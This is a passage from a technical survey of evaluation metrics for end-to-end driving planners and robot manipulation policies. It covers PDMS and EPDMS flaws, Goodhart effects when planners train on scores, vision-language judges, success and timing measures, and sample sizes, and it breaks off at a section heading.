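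*Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the two stages of the full test. The planner first plans from a real camera view, then plans again from several synthetic views near the point where its first plan ended. The second stage tests whether the planner can continue from where its own plan led, which can't be tested with a single recorded view.

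Many papers report EPDMS from the real views alone, and these scores can differ greatly from two-stage scores. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.834 for the planner ReCogDrive-2B on the ordinary test scenes and 0.278 in the two-stage test, which uses harder scenes. The official scoring program has also been corrected, because the old version didn't recompute the total properly after cancelling penalties. *WA-JEPA* (2026) reports scores from before and after the correction under separate names. Comparing two EPDMS figures therefore requires checking the scenes, the number of stages and the program version.

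### Whether these scores predict closed-loop driving

Dauner and colleagues tested PDMS against closed-loop results from 151 planners in the nuPlan simulator. For each of the five types of planner, PDMS agreed with those results better than a score based on displacement error did. This is encouraging, but PDMS reimplements nuPlan's closed-loop score, so similar rules produced both sets of numbers.

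*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* makes a more independent comparison, using published driving scores from Bench2Drive. It found eight planners with results on both benchmarks.

| Measure on recorded drives | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.90 |
| Ego progress | 0.83 |
| Drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time-to-collision | 0.59 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 |

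For displacement error, the paper uses a partly different set of seven planners and reports a correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that lower error always went with better driving. But the seven published pairs of values give a correlation of −0.14. With so few planners, neither figure is distinguishable from chance.

SafeDrive shows the clearest disagreement between the benchmarks. It has the best collision, drivable-area and TTC subscores of the eight planners and the third-best PDMS, 91.6, but the fifth-best driving score, 66.77. Hydra-NeXt has a lower PDMS, 88.6, but a higher driving score, 73.86. According to the paper, SafeDrive drives too cautiously and loses points on Bench2Drive for driving slowly and running out of time.

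That explanation is doubtful, because SafeDrive's progress subscore is the third-highest of the eight and the comparison uses the Bench2Drive protocol, which leaves slow driving out of the driving score. Timeouts could still play a part, as could any of the general differences between open-loop and closed-loop tests, but nobody has tested which is responsible.

Eight planners are too few to say much about individual subscores. Without SafeDrive, the correlation rises from 0.90 to 0.96 for PDMS and from 0.45 to 0.67 for collisions, so the low figure for collisions depends a good deal on one planner. The collision subscores also lie between 97.8 and 99.5, which leaves little room to separate good planners from bad ones. The paper finds that multiplying only the collision, drivable-area and progress subscores predicts the ranking as well as PDMS does. But adding drivable area and progress also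 gives a correlation of 0.90, which suggests that the sample is too small to distinguish between the formulas.

The planners also differ in network size, sensors and training data, and most of the driving scores come from single runs. The 0.90 is decent evidence that PDMS separates weak planners from strong ones, but poor evidence about a difference of a point or two.

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) keeps the comparison with recorded driving but weights errors by uncertainty. In simulation and with a small remote-controlled car, this weighted error tracked closed-loop results better than standard error measures did. The method has not been tested on full-sized cars in city traffic, and according to the paper, subtle driving faults are still hard to predict. The method may suit a team that has recordings but lacks the detailed maps and labelled traffic that PDMS requires.

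### Goodhart's law and the steps in a score

Many developers now both report PDMS and train on it. They use it as a reward in reinforcement learning, or train a network to predict the subscores of many candidate plans so that the car can choose the best one.

Goodhart's law, that a measure used as a target stops being a good measure, therefore applies to PDMS. A correlation such as 0.90 describes the plans that existing planners produce. Training a planner on the score changes its plans, favouring any that score well, whether or not they are good driving.

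Zhu and colleagues looked for the points at which a score and the driving can come apart. They divide the scoring of a plan into four steps:

1. Execution: the controller and the vehicle model turn the plan into motion.
2. Measurement: the scoring program calculates quantities such as acceleration from that motion.
3. Subscores: it converts each quantity into a number from 0 to 1.
4. Aggregation: it combines the subscores.

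Suppose a plan calls for braking at 5 m/s², above NAVSIM's comfort limit of 4.05. If the controller smooths this to 3 m/s², the program measures 3, so the plan gets a comfort subscore of 1 and the full 2/12 for comfort, just as a gentle plan would.

### Differences that leave the score unchanged

Driving direction has no weight in PDMS. Zhu and colleagues showed the effect of this with 42 pairs of plans in 37 scenes. One plan in each pair follows the route, and the other keeps the same speeds but runs up to 3.5 metres to one side, against the direction of the lane. Both plans stay on the road, avoid collisions, and have equal TTC and comfort subscores. The wrong-way plans travel 8.80 metres against traffic on average, yet the average difference in PDMS is 0.00002. If PDMS were multiplied by a direction subscore, as EPDMS is, the wrong-way plans would score about 0.80 lower.

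Comfort is in the formula but hardly affects the result, because only 0.14 percent of the scored plans failed it. Almost every plan that stays on the road without a collision gets the same 2/12 for comfort. This also causes ties. DiffusionDrive v2 chooses from 800 candidate plans, and in 274 of 450 difficult scenes, more than one candidate had the top PDMS. On average, about 147 candidates tied, ranging from smooth plans to ones that swerved repeatedly.

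Because of the controller, other differences between plans also have little effect on the score. Zhu and colleagues measured heading jitter, the sum of the changes in a plan's turning rate from one half-second to the next. Smoothing DiffusionDrive v2's planned positions removed 70 to 74 percent of this jitter and changed the average PDMS by less than 0.01. For another planner, Qwen-Drive, they evened out the planned speeds, which nearly halved the sharpest speed change and lowered PDMS by 0.0002.

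Controllers are meant to smooth rough plans, and passengers feel only the car's resulting motion. A score that is insensitive to jitter in the plan is therefore less worrying than one that is insensitive to wrong-way driving. The insensitivity to jitter matters mainly if someone later uses the planner with a different controller.

### Scores that rose while other measures fell

None of this proves that training makes driving worse, since a planner may have no reason to adopt bad behaviour that the score misses. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared released planners before and after their developers optimised them. Each entry below gives the value before optimisation, then the value after. The first three columns of figures run from 0 to 1, and jitter is in radians.

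| Planner | PDMS | Lane keeping | History comfort | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.983 → 0.977 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.982 → 0.978 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive v1 and v2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.984 → 0.891 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.957 → 0.977 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

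For ReCogDrive-2B, Qwen-Drive and NoRD, the change is from imitation learning to reinforcement learning. The two versions of DiffusionDrive are separate releases, so training on a score may not explain all of the difference between them.

ReCogDrive-2B's PDMS rose by 0.042, but its lane-keeping score fell by 0.058. Its average peak acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s² in the plans but only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s² in the simulated motion, so the controller smoothed out most of the increase.

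NoRD is the counterexample, since its PDMS rose by 0.108 and it also improved on lane keeping, driving direction, history comfort and jitter. The distance between its plans and the simulated motion stayed about the same. It started from a much lower score, so it had more ordinary bad driving to correct. It can also choose only from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may have kept it from making odd plans, although Zhu and colleagues didn't test this.

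NoRD's progress subscore rose by 0.091 even though its plans became slower and shorter. PDMS gives no credit for progress to a plan that crashes or leaves the road, and the share of NoRD's plans that avoided both rose from 81.7 to 92.3 percent. Among those plans, average progress barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.847. To interpret a gain in progress, a reader needs both the pass rate and the average progress among plans that pass.

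### Gains that reversed under another vehicle model

Zhu and colleagues also ran planners in closed loop. They used WorldEngine, a simulator that generates new camera views from recorded drives, and had each planner replan every half second for four seconds. The 288 scenes come from situations where another planner had failed.

Every scene was run with two models of vehicle control. With tracking, the same kind of controller as in NAVSIM follows the plan as well as it can. With playback, the simulator moves the car exactly along the planned path at the planned speed. The table shows how much PDMS changed from the original planner to the optimised one. TOAD is a planner that searches for better-scoring plans while it drives.

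| Planner | Change with tracking | Change with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

Reinforcement learning reduced the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive's car left the road from 66 to 27 with tracking, but raised it from 26 to 111 with playback. The reversals are far larger than chance would explain.

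Qwen-Drive's successive plans show part of what happened. In an earlier set of playback runs, 83 percent of the plans made after reinforcement learning had the car slowing down. But each new plan tended to start at a higher speed than the previous plan had set for that moment, so the car kept accelerating. In one scene it went from 4.9 to 17.1 metres per second in four seconds and left the road. When Zhu and colleagues kept the first plan fixed, switching between tracking and playback made almost no difference to the optimised planner, so the problem appears only when the planner must repeatedly respond to the results of its own plans.

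The reversal shows that the gain depends on the controller as well as the planner, so a team using the planner with its own controller would have to repeat the test. It doesn't show that Qwen-Drive would drive worse on a road after reinforcement learning. Playback is the less realistic model, since no real car follows a plan exactly, and the tracking results suggest it would drive better. The main comparison used recorded traffic that didn't respond to the car, although earlier playback runs with responsive traffic gave similar losses for Qwen-Drive and both ReCogDrive planners.

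### Broader scores and continuous subscores

An obvious remedy is to score more aspects of driving. When Zhu and colleagues rescored the same plans with EPDMS, ReCogDrive-2B's gain shrank from 0.042 to 0.019, and DiffusionDrive's shrank from 0.029 to 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the two-stage test, the gains of Qwen-Drive and both ReCogDrive planners disappeared, while NoRD kept a gain of 0.079. Much of the difference came from extended comfort, where Qwen-Drive's score fell from 0.813 to 0.342 in the real views.

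Training on the broader score may also help. TOAD's search slightly reduced compliance with driving direction when its target was PDMS, but slightly increased it when the target included direction. The two versions of TOAD also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

A planner can go the wrong way and still lose few points on a broader score, because ego progress doesn't directly measure whether a car obeys its turn command. In *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025) gave planners a different command from the one the human driver had followed. The planners ignored more than 30 percent of these commands at intersections.

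Another remedy is to replace pass-or-fail subscores with continuous ones, so that a plan just inside a limit scores lower than a gentle one. Zhu and colleagues tried three continuous versions of comfort on fixed plans. DiffusionDrive v2 still scored higher than v1 under all three and kept 65 to 98 percent of its advantage. Continuous comfort scores distinguish more plans, but they still measure motion after the controller has smoothed it.

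### Excusing what the human driver did

Extra rules can also penalize good driving. A driver who moves over to pass a stopped van, for example, can fail lane keeping. To handle this, NAVSIM gives every plan a score of 1 on a rule in any scene where the human driver scores 0 on it.

The rule also removes the penalty for errors unrelated to the human's manoeuvre. If the human moved left around a van, a plan that drifts right for no reason still gets full marks for lane keeping. NAVSIM's developers warned that the rule could hide important failures.

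Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, found a case in which it hid nearly all of them. They used EPDMS, scored out of 100, to evaluate a "blind" driver that drives straight ahead with no information about other road users.

| Driver | Affected installation | Faulty step bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, straight ahead | 79.6 | 13.3 |
| Replay of the human drive | 74.0 | 88.9 |
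| DiffusionDrive | 73.7 | 85.3 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 67.1 | 86.2 |

The cause was a numerical fault in the scoring program, which estimates the car's speeds from the planned positions before simulating a plan. With one combination of software libraries, the estimate was so wrong that the simulated car ended up kilometres off the road. The human's drive goes through the same calculation, so it also appeared to leave the road in almost every scene, and the program then did not penalize any other driver for leaving the road in those scenes.

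When Wei and colleagues replaced only the faulty calculation on 450 scenes and kept the rule about human faults, the blind driver dropped back to last place. It had ranked higher because the calculation was faulty and the rule turned that fault into credit. This finding applies to the installation they audited, so it is not a reason to dismiss published EPDMS scores. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, found no human replay off by more than 100 metres in any of NAVSIM's 103,288 training scenes. Still, scoring a blind driver takes little effort, and if it beats the human replay, something is wrong with the installation.

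The rule does less obvious harm when developers use it to produce training data. GTRS-Dense learns to predict the subscores of 16,384 candidate plans in each scene. If the human driver failed a check, the training data mark all 16,384 plans as passing it. Guo and colleagues found that this erased a real difference between candidates in 11,237 scenes, about 11 percent, mostly for lane keeping. In a typical scene where the human's lane-keeping failure was excused, 14,391 of the candidates had also failed that check before the rule changed their labels to passes.

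They then briefly continued training GTRS-Dense on the original, unexcused labels. In test scenes where the rule applied, its lane keeping improved by about 2.5 to 3.5 points, although successive plans became less consistent. The two versions' EPDMS scores didn't clearly differ, even with the rule switched off. An exception that is reasonable for scoring one plan can therefore be a poor training signal for a planner that chooses among thousands.

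### Models that judge the driving

A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, might recognise when breaking a rule is justified. *DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained one to choose the better of two plans. The model receives camera images, an overhead map showing both plans, the car's speed and acceleration, and the subscores for progress and lane keeping.

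On 1,166 test pairs, DriveCritic agreed with the human label 76.0 percent of the time, compared with 41.4 percent for EPDMS and 55.2 percent for GPT-5 without extra training. The comparison puts EPDMS at a disadvantage because Song and colleagues chose pairs on which they expected it to fail. One of the researchers also labelled the whole test set.

Every pair consists of the human driver's path and an alternative, and the label favours the human path in 912 of the 1,166 pairs. Always choosing the human path would therefore be right 78.2 percent of the time, slightly more often than DriveCritic. DriveCritic's input doesn't identify the human path, so its result still reflects some judgement, but a developer who has the recording could do as well by choosing the path with the lower displacement error.

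*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the vision-language model only to decide which rules apply to the scene. Ordinary code then checks the plan against those rules, and the score is the weighted average of the results. If the safe plan with progress 0.8 leaves its lane to pass roadworks, EPDMS gives it 13/16, or 0.813. Dropping lane keeping from the average raises the score to 13/14, or 0.929. This division makes sense because vision-language models are poor at judging exact distances, which code can calculate from the map.

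Sun and colleagues asked people whether human drivers had behaved reasonably in 33,577 two-second clips, selected because the drivers scored badly on the usual rules. They measured how often each metric scored a reasonable clip above an unreasonable one, where chance would give 50 percent. DriveJudge reached 78.9 percent on the test clips and EPDMS 57.7 percent. Selecting clips this way puts EPDMS at a disadvantage, and DriveJudge had trained on clips of the same kind.

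On 862 of DriveCritic's pairs, with unclear ones removed, DriveJudge agreed with the label 82.8 percent of the time, compared with 76.3 percent for DriveCritic, 70.5 percent for displacement error and 56.5 percent for EPDMS. On this test, DriveJudge clearly beat the strategy of always preferring the human path, so the result is the stronger evidence for a judge of this type.

Worryingly, DriveJudge's published formula averages the collision check with the other rules, so a crash only lowers the score, whereas in EPDMS it sets the score to zero. Sun and colleagues also haven't tested DriveJudge in closed loop or as a reward. Goodhart's law applies to learned judges too, and a planner trained on DriveJudge's scores might learn bad plans that the judge scores too highly.

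The choice between DriveJudge and EPDMS may not matter much for ranking planners on ordinary scenes. Sun and colleagues used both to score eight planners on NAVSIM's test set. Every planner scored higher on DriveJudge than on EPDMS, but the rankings were the same except that two adjacent planners swapped places.

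## Measuring completion time and failure rate for robots

Robot papers often report just two numbers, the share of runs that failed and the time a run took. Both depend on what the evaluator counts as success and on when the evaluator stops a run that isn't working.

### Who decides that a run succeeded

In a simulator, the position of every object is available, so success is usually decided by a rule that compares positions with thresholds. On a real robot those positions are hard to measure, so a person often judges success by watching. The two methods can give different results for the same behaviour. In *World Models for Learning Dexterous Hand-Object Interactions from Human Videos* (2025), a simulated grasp succeeds if the robot's wrist is within 20 cm of the object and the gripper touches it for about one second. On the real robot, an observer checks whether the gripper holds the object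 securely. A gripper that only rests against a cup would therefore pass in the simulator but fail on the real robot.

Mensah and Kress-Gazit (2026), in *SPECOLA*, show how much a success threshold can affect a robot's measured failure rate. In one task from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, the robot puts two mugs on two plates. A run succeeds if each mug touches its plate with its centre less than 30 mm from the plate's centre. Over 50 runs each, a policy called VLA-Adapter scored 100 percent and π0.5 scored 90 percent. In all five of π0.5's failures, both mugs were resting on their plates and the robot missed the threshold by no more than 4 mm. Someone judging by the instruction would have passed these runs, which would put π0.5 at 100 percent too.

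The same rule can also be too lenient, because a run counts as a success at the first moment the mugs are in place. Mensah and Kress-Gazit let another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, continue for one second after each of its 47 successes on this task, and the goal condition held for the whole second in only 16 runs. In one run, a mug touched the plate while still in the gripper, which then lifted it by 26.5 mm. Some of the 31 unstable runs might have ended well with more time, so the true success rate is unclear, but it could be far below the reported 94 percent. Requiring the goal to hold for a second or more would be a simple improvement.

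Some definitions of success cover how the robot reaches the goal. In one task in *FM-VLA* (2026), the robot looks for a block under two cups and fails if it lifts the same cup twice, even if it ends up with the block. Others contain requirements that the robot never receives. *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes failures in which the success check used a numerical threshold missing from the instruction, so an agent could follow the instruction and still fail.

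### Vision-language models as judges

Watching thousands of recordings takes a long time, so researchers increasingly use vision-language models to classify each run as a success or failure. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. No model scored above 0.60 on precise assembly, where only a few dozen pixels may show whether a part is properly seated.

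Errors of this size also shrink the measured differences between robots. Suppose a judge passes 90 percent of real successes and 36 percent of real failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.77. A robot that succeeds half the time would score 63 percent, and one that succeeds 80 percent of the time would score 79 percent, so a real difference of 30 points would be measured as 16.

Training a judge specifically for robots doesn't reliably help. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2 percent on 268 new runs of a robot model that the judge had seen in training. On 459 runs from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, the judge scored a success higher than a failure 89.0 percent of the time, compared with 90.0 percent for the same model without the training. All five specialised judges that Navasardyan and colleagues could compare with their original models also did worse. Anyone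 using such a judge should therefore check a sample of its verdicts by hand, on their own robot and task.

### Time limits, retries and help

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, recommends stating the time limit and how retries, aborted runs and human assistance are treated. It points out that 90 percent success with retries is not equivalent to 90 percent at the first attempt. For example, if attempts are independent, a robot with a 54 percent chance of success on each attempt reaches 90 percent when allowed three attempts (1 − 0.46³ = 0.90).

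Retries are often acceptable in practice, such as when a warehouse robot drops a parcel and picks it up again. *RoboTeam* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents control many robot arms, allows retries but reports completion separately from the share of steps that failed at least once. It also counts the tasks completed within 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours to show how much the result depends on the time limit.

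The denominator of a success rate should include runs that reach the time limit, as it does in *ManipScope* (2026). If a robot has 60 successes, 10 failures and 30 timeouts, its success rate is 60 percent. Leaving out the timeouts would raise it to 86 percent. Runs in which a person helped are best reported as a separate outcome, because counting them as successes credits the robot with the person's work.

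Reports of completion time also need to state what was timed, because timing only the robot's movement can make a very slow system look fast. In *Boundary-Aware Policy Learning for Agent-Orchestrated Robot Manipulation*, a language model sends commands to a robot. The median trial took 18.2 minutes on one benchmark and 32.8 minutes on another, but the robot moved for less than a minute. The language model's computation took up most of the time.

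### Why the average time of successes misleads

Suppose robot A succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, taking 20 seconds each time, and robot B succeeds in 6 of 10, taking 12 seconds each time. Each failed attempt runs to the 60-second limit. Robot A then takes 8 × 20 + 2 × 60 = 280 seconds for its ten attempts, and robot B takes 6 × 12 + 4 × 60 = 312 seconds.

| Measure | Robot A | Robot B | Better result |
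|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 60% | A |
| Mean time of successes | 20 s | 12 s | B |
| Median time, failures counted as 60 s | 20 s | 12 s | B |
| Mean time, failures counted as 60 s | 28 s | 31.2 s | A |
| Mean time, failures counted as twice the robot's own mean success time | 24 s | 16.8 s | B |
| Successes per hour | 103 | 69 | A |

A completes about 50% more tasks per hour than B, but B looks faster if the average covers only successes. That average can also get worse when a robot improves. If A learned to complete its two failed attempts in 50 seconds each, its failure rate would fall to zero, but its mean success time would rise from 20 to 26 seconds.

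### Penalised time

One remedy is to give each failed run a time. In *A Schema Bounded Language Model for Refining Robot Policies*, Dong, Saint-Germain and colleagues (2026) record each timeout as the time limit, then report the median and the 90th percentile. The 90th percentile is useful because the median can still be the time of a successful run when almost half the runs fail.

The ranking can depend on the size of the penalty for failure. If the same penalty applies to both robots, A has the lower mean when the penalty is more than 44 seconds, and B does when it is less. The time limit is a reasonable penalty when the only harm from a failure is lost time.

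Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn the Task, Not the Schedule*, instead count each failure as twice the policy's own mean success time:

penalised time = (2 − success rate) × mean time of successes

This gives a faster robot a smaller penalty for each failure, 24 seconds for B and 40 for A. In the paper's simulated task of putting an object in a cabinet, one policy succeeded only once in 50 runs from a certain starting position, yet its penalised time of 8.1 seconds was better than the 10.6 seconds of a policy that succeeded 22 times from the same position. By the formula, the first policy's one success took about 4 seconds, so each of its 49 failures counted as only about 8 seconds. Hu and colleagues print the success rate next to each time, which reveals the problem, but using the same penalty for every policy would avoid it. Their measure is also undefined for a policy that never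 succeeds.

### Throughput and path length

Throughput, the number of successes per hour, doesn't require an invented penalty for failures, but it depends on how long failures last. If a monitor stopped A's and B's failing attempts after 15 seconds, B would complete 164 tasks an hour and A 152. Throughput also counts a failure only as lost time, which is wrong if the robot has broken something. Laboratory figures usually leave out the time people spend resetting the scene between attempts.

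For robots that have to find their way to a place, researchers often use success weighted by path length (SPL):

SPL = average over all runs of success × shortest path / max(path taken, shortest path)

Success weighted by Path Length (SPL) scores a failed run 0 and a successful run by the shortest path length divided by the distance travelled. A robot that reaches its goal in 12.5 metres when the shortest path is 10 scores 0.8. SPL measures efficiency only by distance, so standing in a doorway for five minutes doesn't lower a robot's score. It can also rank a less reliable robot higher. A robot that succeeds in 8 runs out of 10 on paths 25 percent too long scores 0.64, while one that succeeds in 7 out of 10 on the shortest path scores 0.70.

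### The time-to-success curve

Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, proposes plotting the share of tasks completed within each length of time. Robot A's curve stays at zero until 20 seconds, then jumps to 80 percent and stays there. Robot B's jumps to 60 percent at 12 seconds. The gap between each plateau and 100 percent is the share of tasks never completed. The curves cross at 20 seconds, so B is better for a job that allows 15 seconds, while A is better for one that allows 30.

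On real data, PhAIL separates failures from unfinished attempts. An item that the robot loses outside the bins counts as never completed. If time runs out while the robot is still trying, the item is recorded only as needing longer than the time observed. The Kaplan–Meier method, which is standard in medicine for analysing survival times, estimates the curve from both kinds of record. It assumes that unfinished attempts would have succeeded as often as others that had already lasted as long. This seems to overestimate how often a robot stuck repeating the same bad grasp would succeed.

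In the PhAIL experiment, a single robot arm moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. Arkhangelskiy trained four publicly available policies on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours of data, using each policy's default settings. Software picked the policy for each run at random, and the operator did not know which one was running. The policies had 30 seconds per item. For comparison, people drove the same arm by remote control in 396 runs.

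| Driver | Mean time per item | Speed relative to a person | Chance of beating a person's time | Runs ending in a safety stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by remote control | 10.5 s | 100% | – | – |
| π0.5 | 77.7 s | 13.8% | 10.0% | 4.2% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 77.2 s | 13.3% | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| ACT | 100.9 s | 10.5% | 13.4% | 2.0% |
| SmolVLA | 165.8 s | 6.4% | 2.7% | 18.6% |

An item never completed counts as 240 seconds in the mean time. The relative speed is the person's mean time divided by the policy's, computed for each kind of object and then averaged. The best policies were about seven times slower than the person, measured by mean time.

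SmolVLA is last on every measure, but the best model depends on the measure. GR00T has the lowest mean time and completed the most items within 30 seconds (51 percent, against 47 for π0.5 and 44 for ACT). π0.5 has the highest relative speed, but there are too few runs to confirm its small lead over GR00T. ACT is the most likely to beat a person's time on an item because it has more very quick successes, but it falls behind on items that take longer.

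These rankings hold for one arm, one kind of task and untuned training. GR00T's completion rate differed by 22 percentage points depending on whether the workstation's camera and bin were on the same side, which is more than the gap between GR00T and π0.5.

### Comparing a robot with a person

A failure rate needs a reference point too. Gavenski and colleagues give the example of counting how often a robot falls during a run. A few falls are a poor result compared with human competitors, who almost never fall in a race, but may be good compared with other robots. The runs being compared also have to cover the same distance and ground.

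The right human baseline depends on the question. PhAIL's human operators remotely controlled the same arm that the policies used, so the comparison shows how much better the control could be with that hardware. A company deciding whether to automate a packing station needs to know how fast a person works by hand. Arkhangelskiy mentions a human pace of about 2.7 seconds per item, apparently for manual work. Compared with that pace, the best policies would be almost 30 times slower, and the remote operators about 4 times slower.

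### Partial credit for tasks with several steps

Success rates fall quickly as tasks get longer. If a robot has a 90 percent chance of completing each step it reaches, it finishes a five-step task only 59 percent of the time. Unless the score gives partial credit, an attempt that fails at the last step counts the same as one in which the robot never starts.

*Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) recommends reporting both the share of tasks completed in full and the share of sub-tasks completed. The two measures can rank robots differently. Suppose robot C always completes the first four of five steps and never the fifth, while robot D completes all five in 6 runs out of 10 and none in the other 4. C completes 80 percent of the sub-tasks and D only 60 percent, but C never completes the whole task. If the fifth step is closing a freezer door,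 C leaves the door open every time, which may be worse than not attempting the task.

Partial credit can also give the same score to very different failures. Mensah and Kress-Gazit looked at a simulated benchmark task in which a robot stacks three bowls, earning 100 points for a complete success and 15 for stacking two. All six of π0.5's failures received 15 points. In one, the bowls were properly stacked but the arms had not returned to their starting position, while in another the arms had returned but the bowls had tipped over.

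A simpler form of partial credit uses a strict and a loose definition of success. In *VT-Bridge* (2026), a run meets the loose definition if the robot makes the intended contact with the object, and the strict one if it finishes the task. The paper also reports the ratio of strict to loose successes. If a robot makes contact in 40 of 50 runs and finishes the task in 10, the ratio is 25 percent, which points to a problem after contact. The ratio means little alone, since a robot that makes contact in only two runs and finishes the task in both scores 100 percent.

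In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), a mobile robot succeeded in 85.3 percent of 600 basic actions and 78.3 percent of 60 complete tasks. If every action had to work the first time, even a two-action task would succeed only about 73 percent of the time. The robot could probably repeat failed actions, so neither figure can be calculated from the other.

### Movement, force and interventions

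Evaluators also measure how the robot moves. Yang, Eppner and colleagues list the length of the gripper's path and the smoothness of its motion. *Video2Sim2Real* (2026) reports jerk, a safety rate and completion time alongside success. A robot that barely moves scores well on both path length and jerk, so it makes sense to compare two robots on these metrics only for tasks that both completed.

Contact force can reveal problems in successful runs. Mensah and Kress-Gazit had simulated robots turn on a stove and put a coffee pot on it. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 49 of 50 runs and π0.5 in all 50, but the force on the robot exceeded a limit of 140 newtons in 42 and 47 of those successes, respectively, always while a finger was pressing the stove's button. The limit comes from a standard for robots that work near people, so exceeding it on a button isn't necessarily dangerous. A more lenient rule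 allowed forces up to 280 newtons if they dropped below 140 within half a second. OpenVLA-OFT still broke it in 15 successful runs and π0.5 in 12, mostly by pressing for too long.

*Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) measures recovery as the number of times a robot recovers from a mistake divided by the number of chances it had to recover. A robot that makes few mistakes may have very few chances, so the two counts are more informative than the percentage.

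For robots at work, the number of human interventions per hour matters as much as the share of time without them. A robot that needs one five-minute intervention an hour runs by itself about 92 percent of the time. A robot that needs thirty ten-second interventions an hour runs by itself for the same share of time, but someone has to attend to it every two minutes.

### Results reported in 2026

The highest success rates come from companies' own tests on tasks they selected. Generalist's *GEN-1*, an April 2026 robot model announcement, reports success rates above 99 percent on several simple tasks, with about one hour of robot data for each result. The Robot Report lists six tasks, including folding 86 T-shirts in a row and packing more than 1,800 blocks in a row. The average success rate was 99 percent, compared with 64 percent for the company's previous model and 19 percent for policies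 trained from scratch. RoboHorizon's *Generalist's GEN-1 Brain Hits 99% Success, 3x Speed* (2026) reports that the robot assembles a box in 12.1 seconds, down from about 34.

The long unbroken runs are good evidence for these particular tasks, although a robot that failed on 3 shirts in 100 would have about a 7 percent chance of folding 86 in a row. SiliconANGLE (2026) notes that some complex tasks did not reach 99 percent. The company's later model, GEN-1.5, faced a much harder test, in which it saw one demonstration of each task and had no further training. IoT Tech News reports that it averaged 59 percent over ten tasks.

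Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, has published results from customers' sites. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) says that Physical Intelligence's π0.6 model ran a laundry robot autonomously 92 percent of the time and packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, or about one every 22 seconds. Physical Intelligence also published a customer statement that mentions a remote intervention team, so the hourly figure may include items packed with human help.

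Research laboratories report much lower rates for publicly available policies. *Foresight* (2026) tested four policies on real robots, with 40 to 44 runs per task, and found success rates between 8 and 65 percent. When arranging objects, SmolVLA succeeded in 65 percent of runs and π0.5 in 22 percent, although π0.5 did better than SmolVLA in PhAIL and in Cowling's tests. A success rate therefore reflects the training data, robot and task as well as the policy, and is a poor guide to how the same policy will do elsewhere.

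The wording of the instruction can matter as much as any of these. BusinessGhana reported that a Physical Intelligence model succeeded 5 percent of the time in an early experiment with an air fryer. After the researchers spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task, the success rate rose to 95 percent.

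## Deciding how many runs are enough

Many success rates in robot papers come from only 10 or 20 runs, so luck can shift them a good deal. In driving tests, the worst crashes are so rare that millions of kilometres may contain none.

### Sampling error in a success rate

A robot that succeeds 70 percent of the time in the long run won't succeed in exactly 14 of every 20 runs. If the runs are independent, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one is the standard error:

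standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the success rate as a fraction and n is the number of runs. For p = 0.7 and n = 20, the standard error is about 10 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many runs.

A 95 percent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 experiments. The simplest method takes p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but the range then has no width when a robot succeeds every time, as if ten successes proved that it never fails. The Wilson interval avoids this:

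interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the Wilson interval for every possible result in 10 runs, including the three below.

| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| 5 of 10 | 24–76% |
| 10 of 10 | 72–100% |
| 12 of 20 | 39–78% |
| 16 of 20 | 58–92% |
| 80 of 100 | 71–87% |

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, calculates how many runs are needed to estimate a success rate near 50 percent, where the uncertainty is greatest. An interval of plus or minus 20 percentage points takes 21 runs, 10 points takes 93, and 5 points takes 381.

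Few papers come close to the larger numbers. Of the 89 papers with real-robot experiments in that survey, 19 didn't state the number of runs. Among papers that gave a number per task or condition, the most common was 10. Arkhangelskiy looked at 13 papers on general-purpose robot policies and found that they typically used 10 to 20 runs per condition and reported no confidence intervals.

### 16 successes against 12

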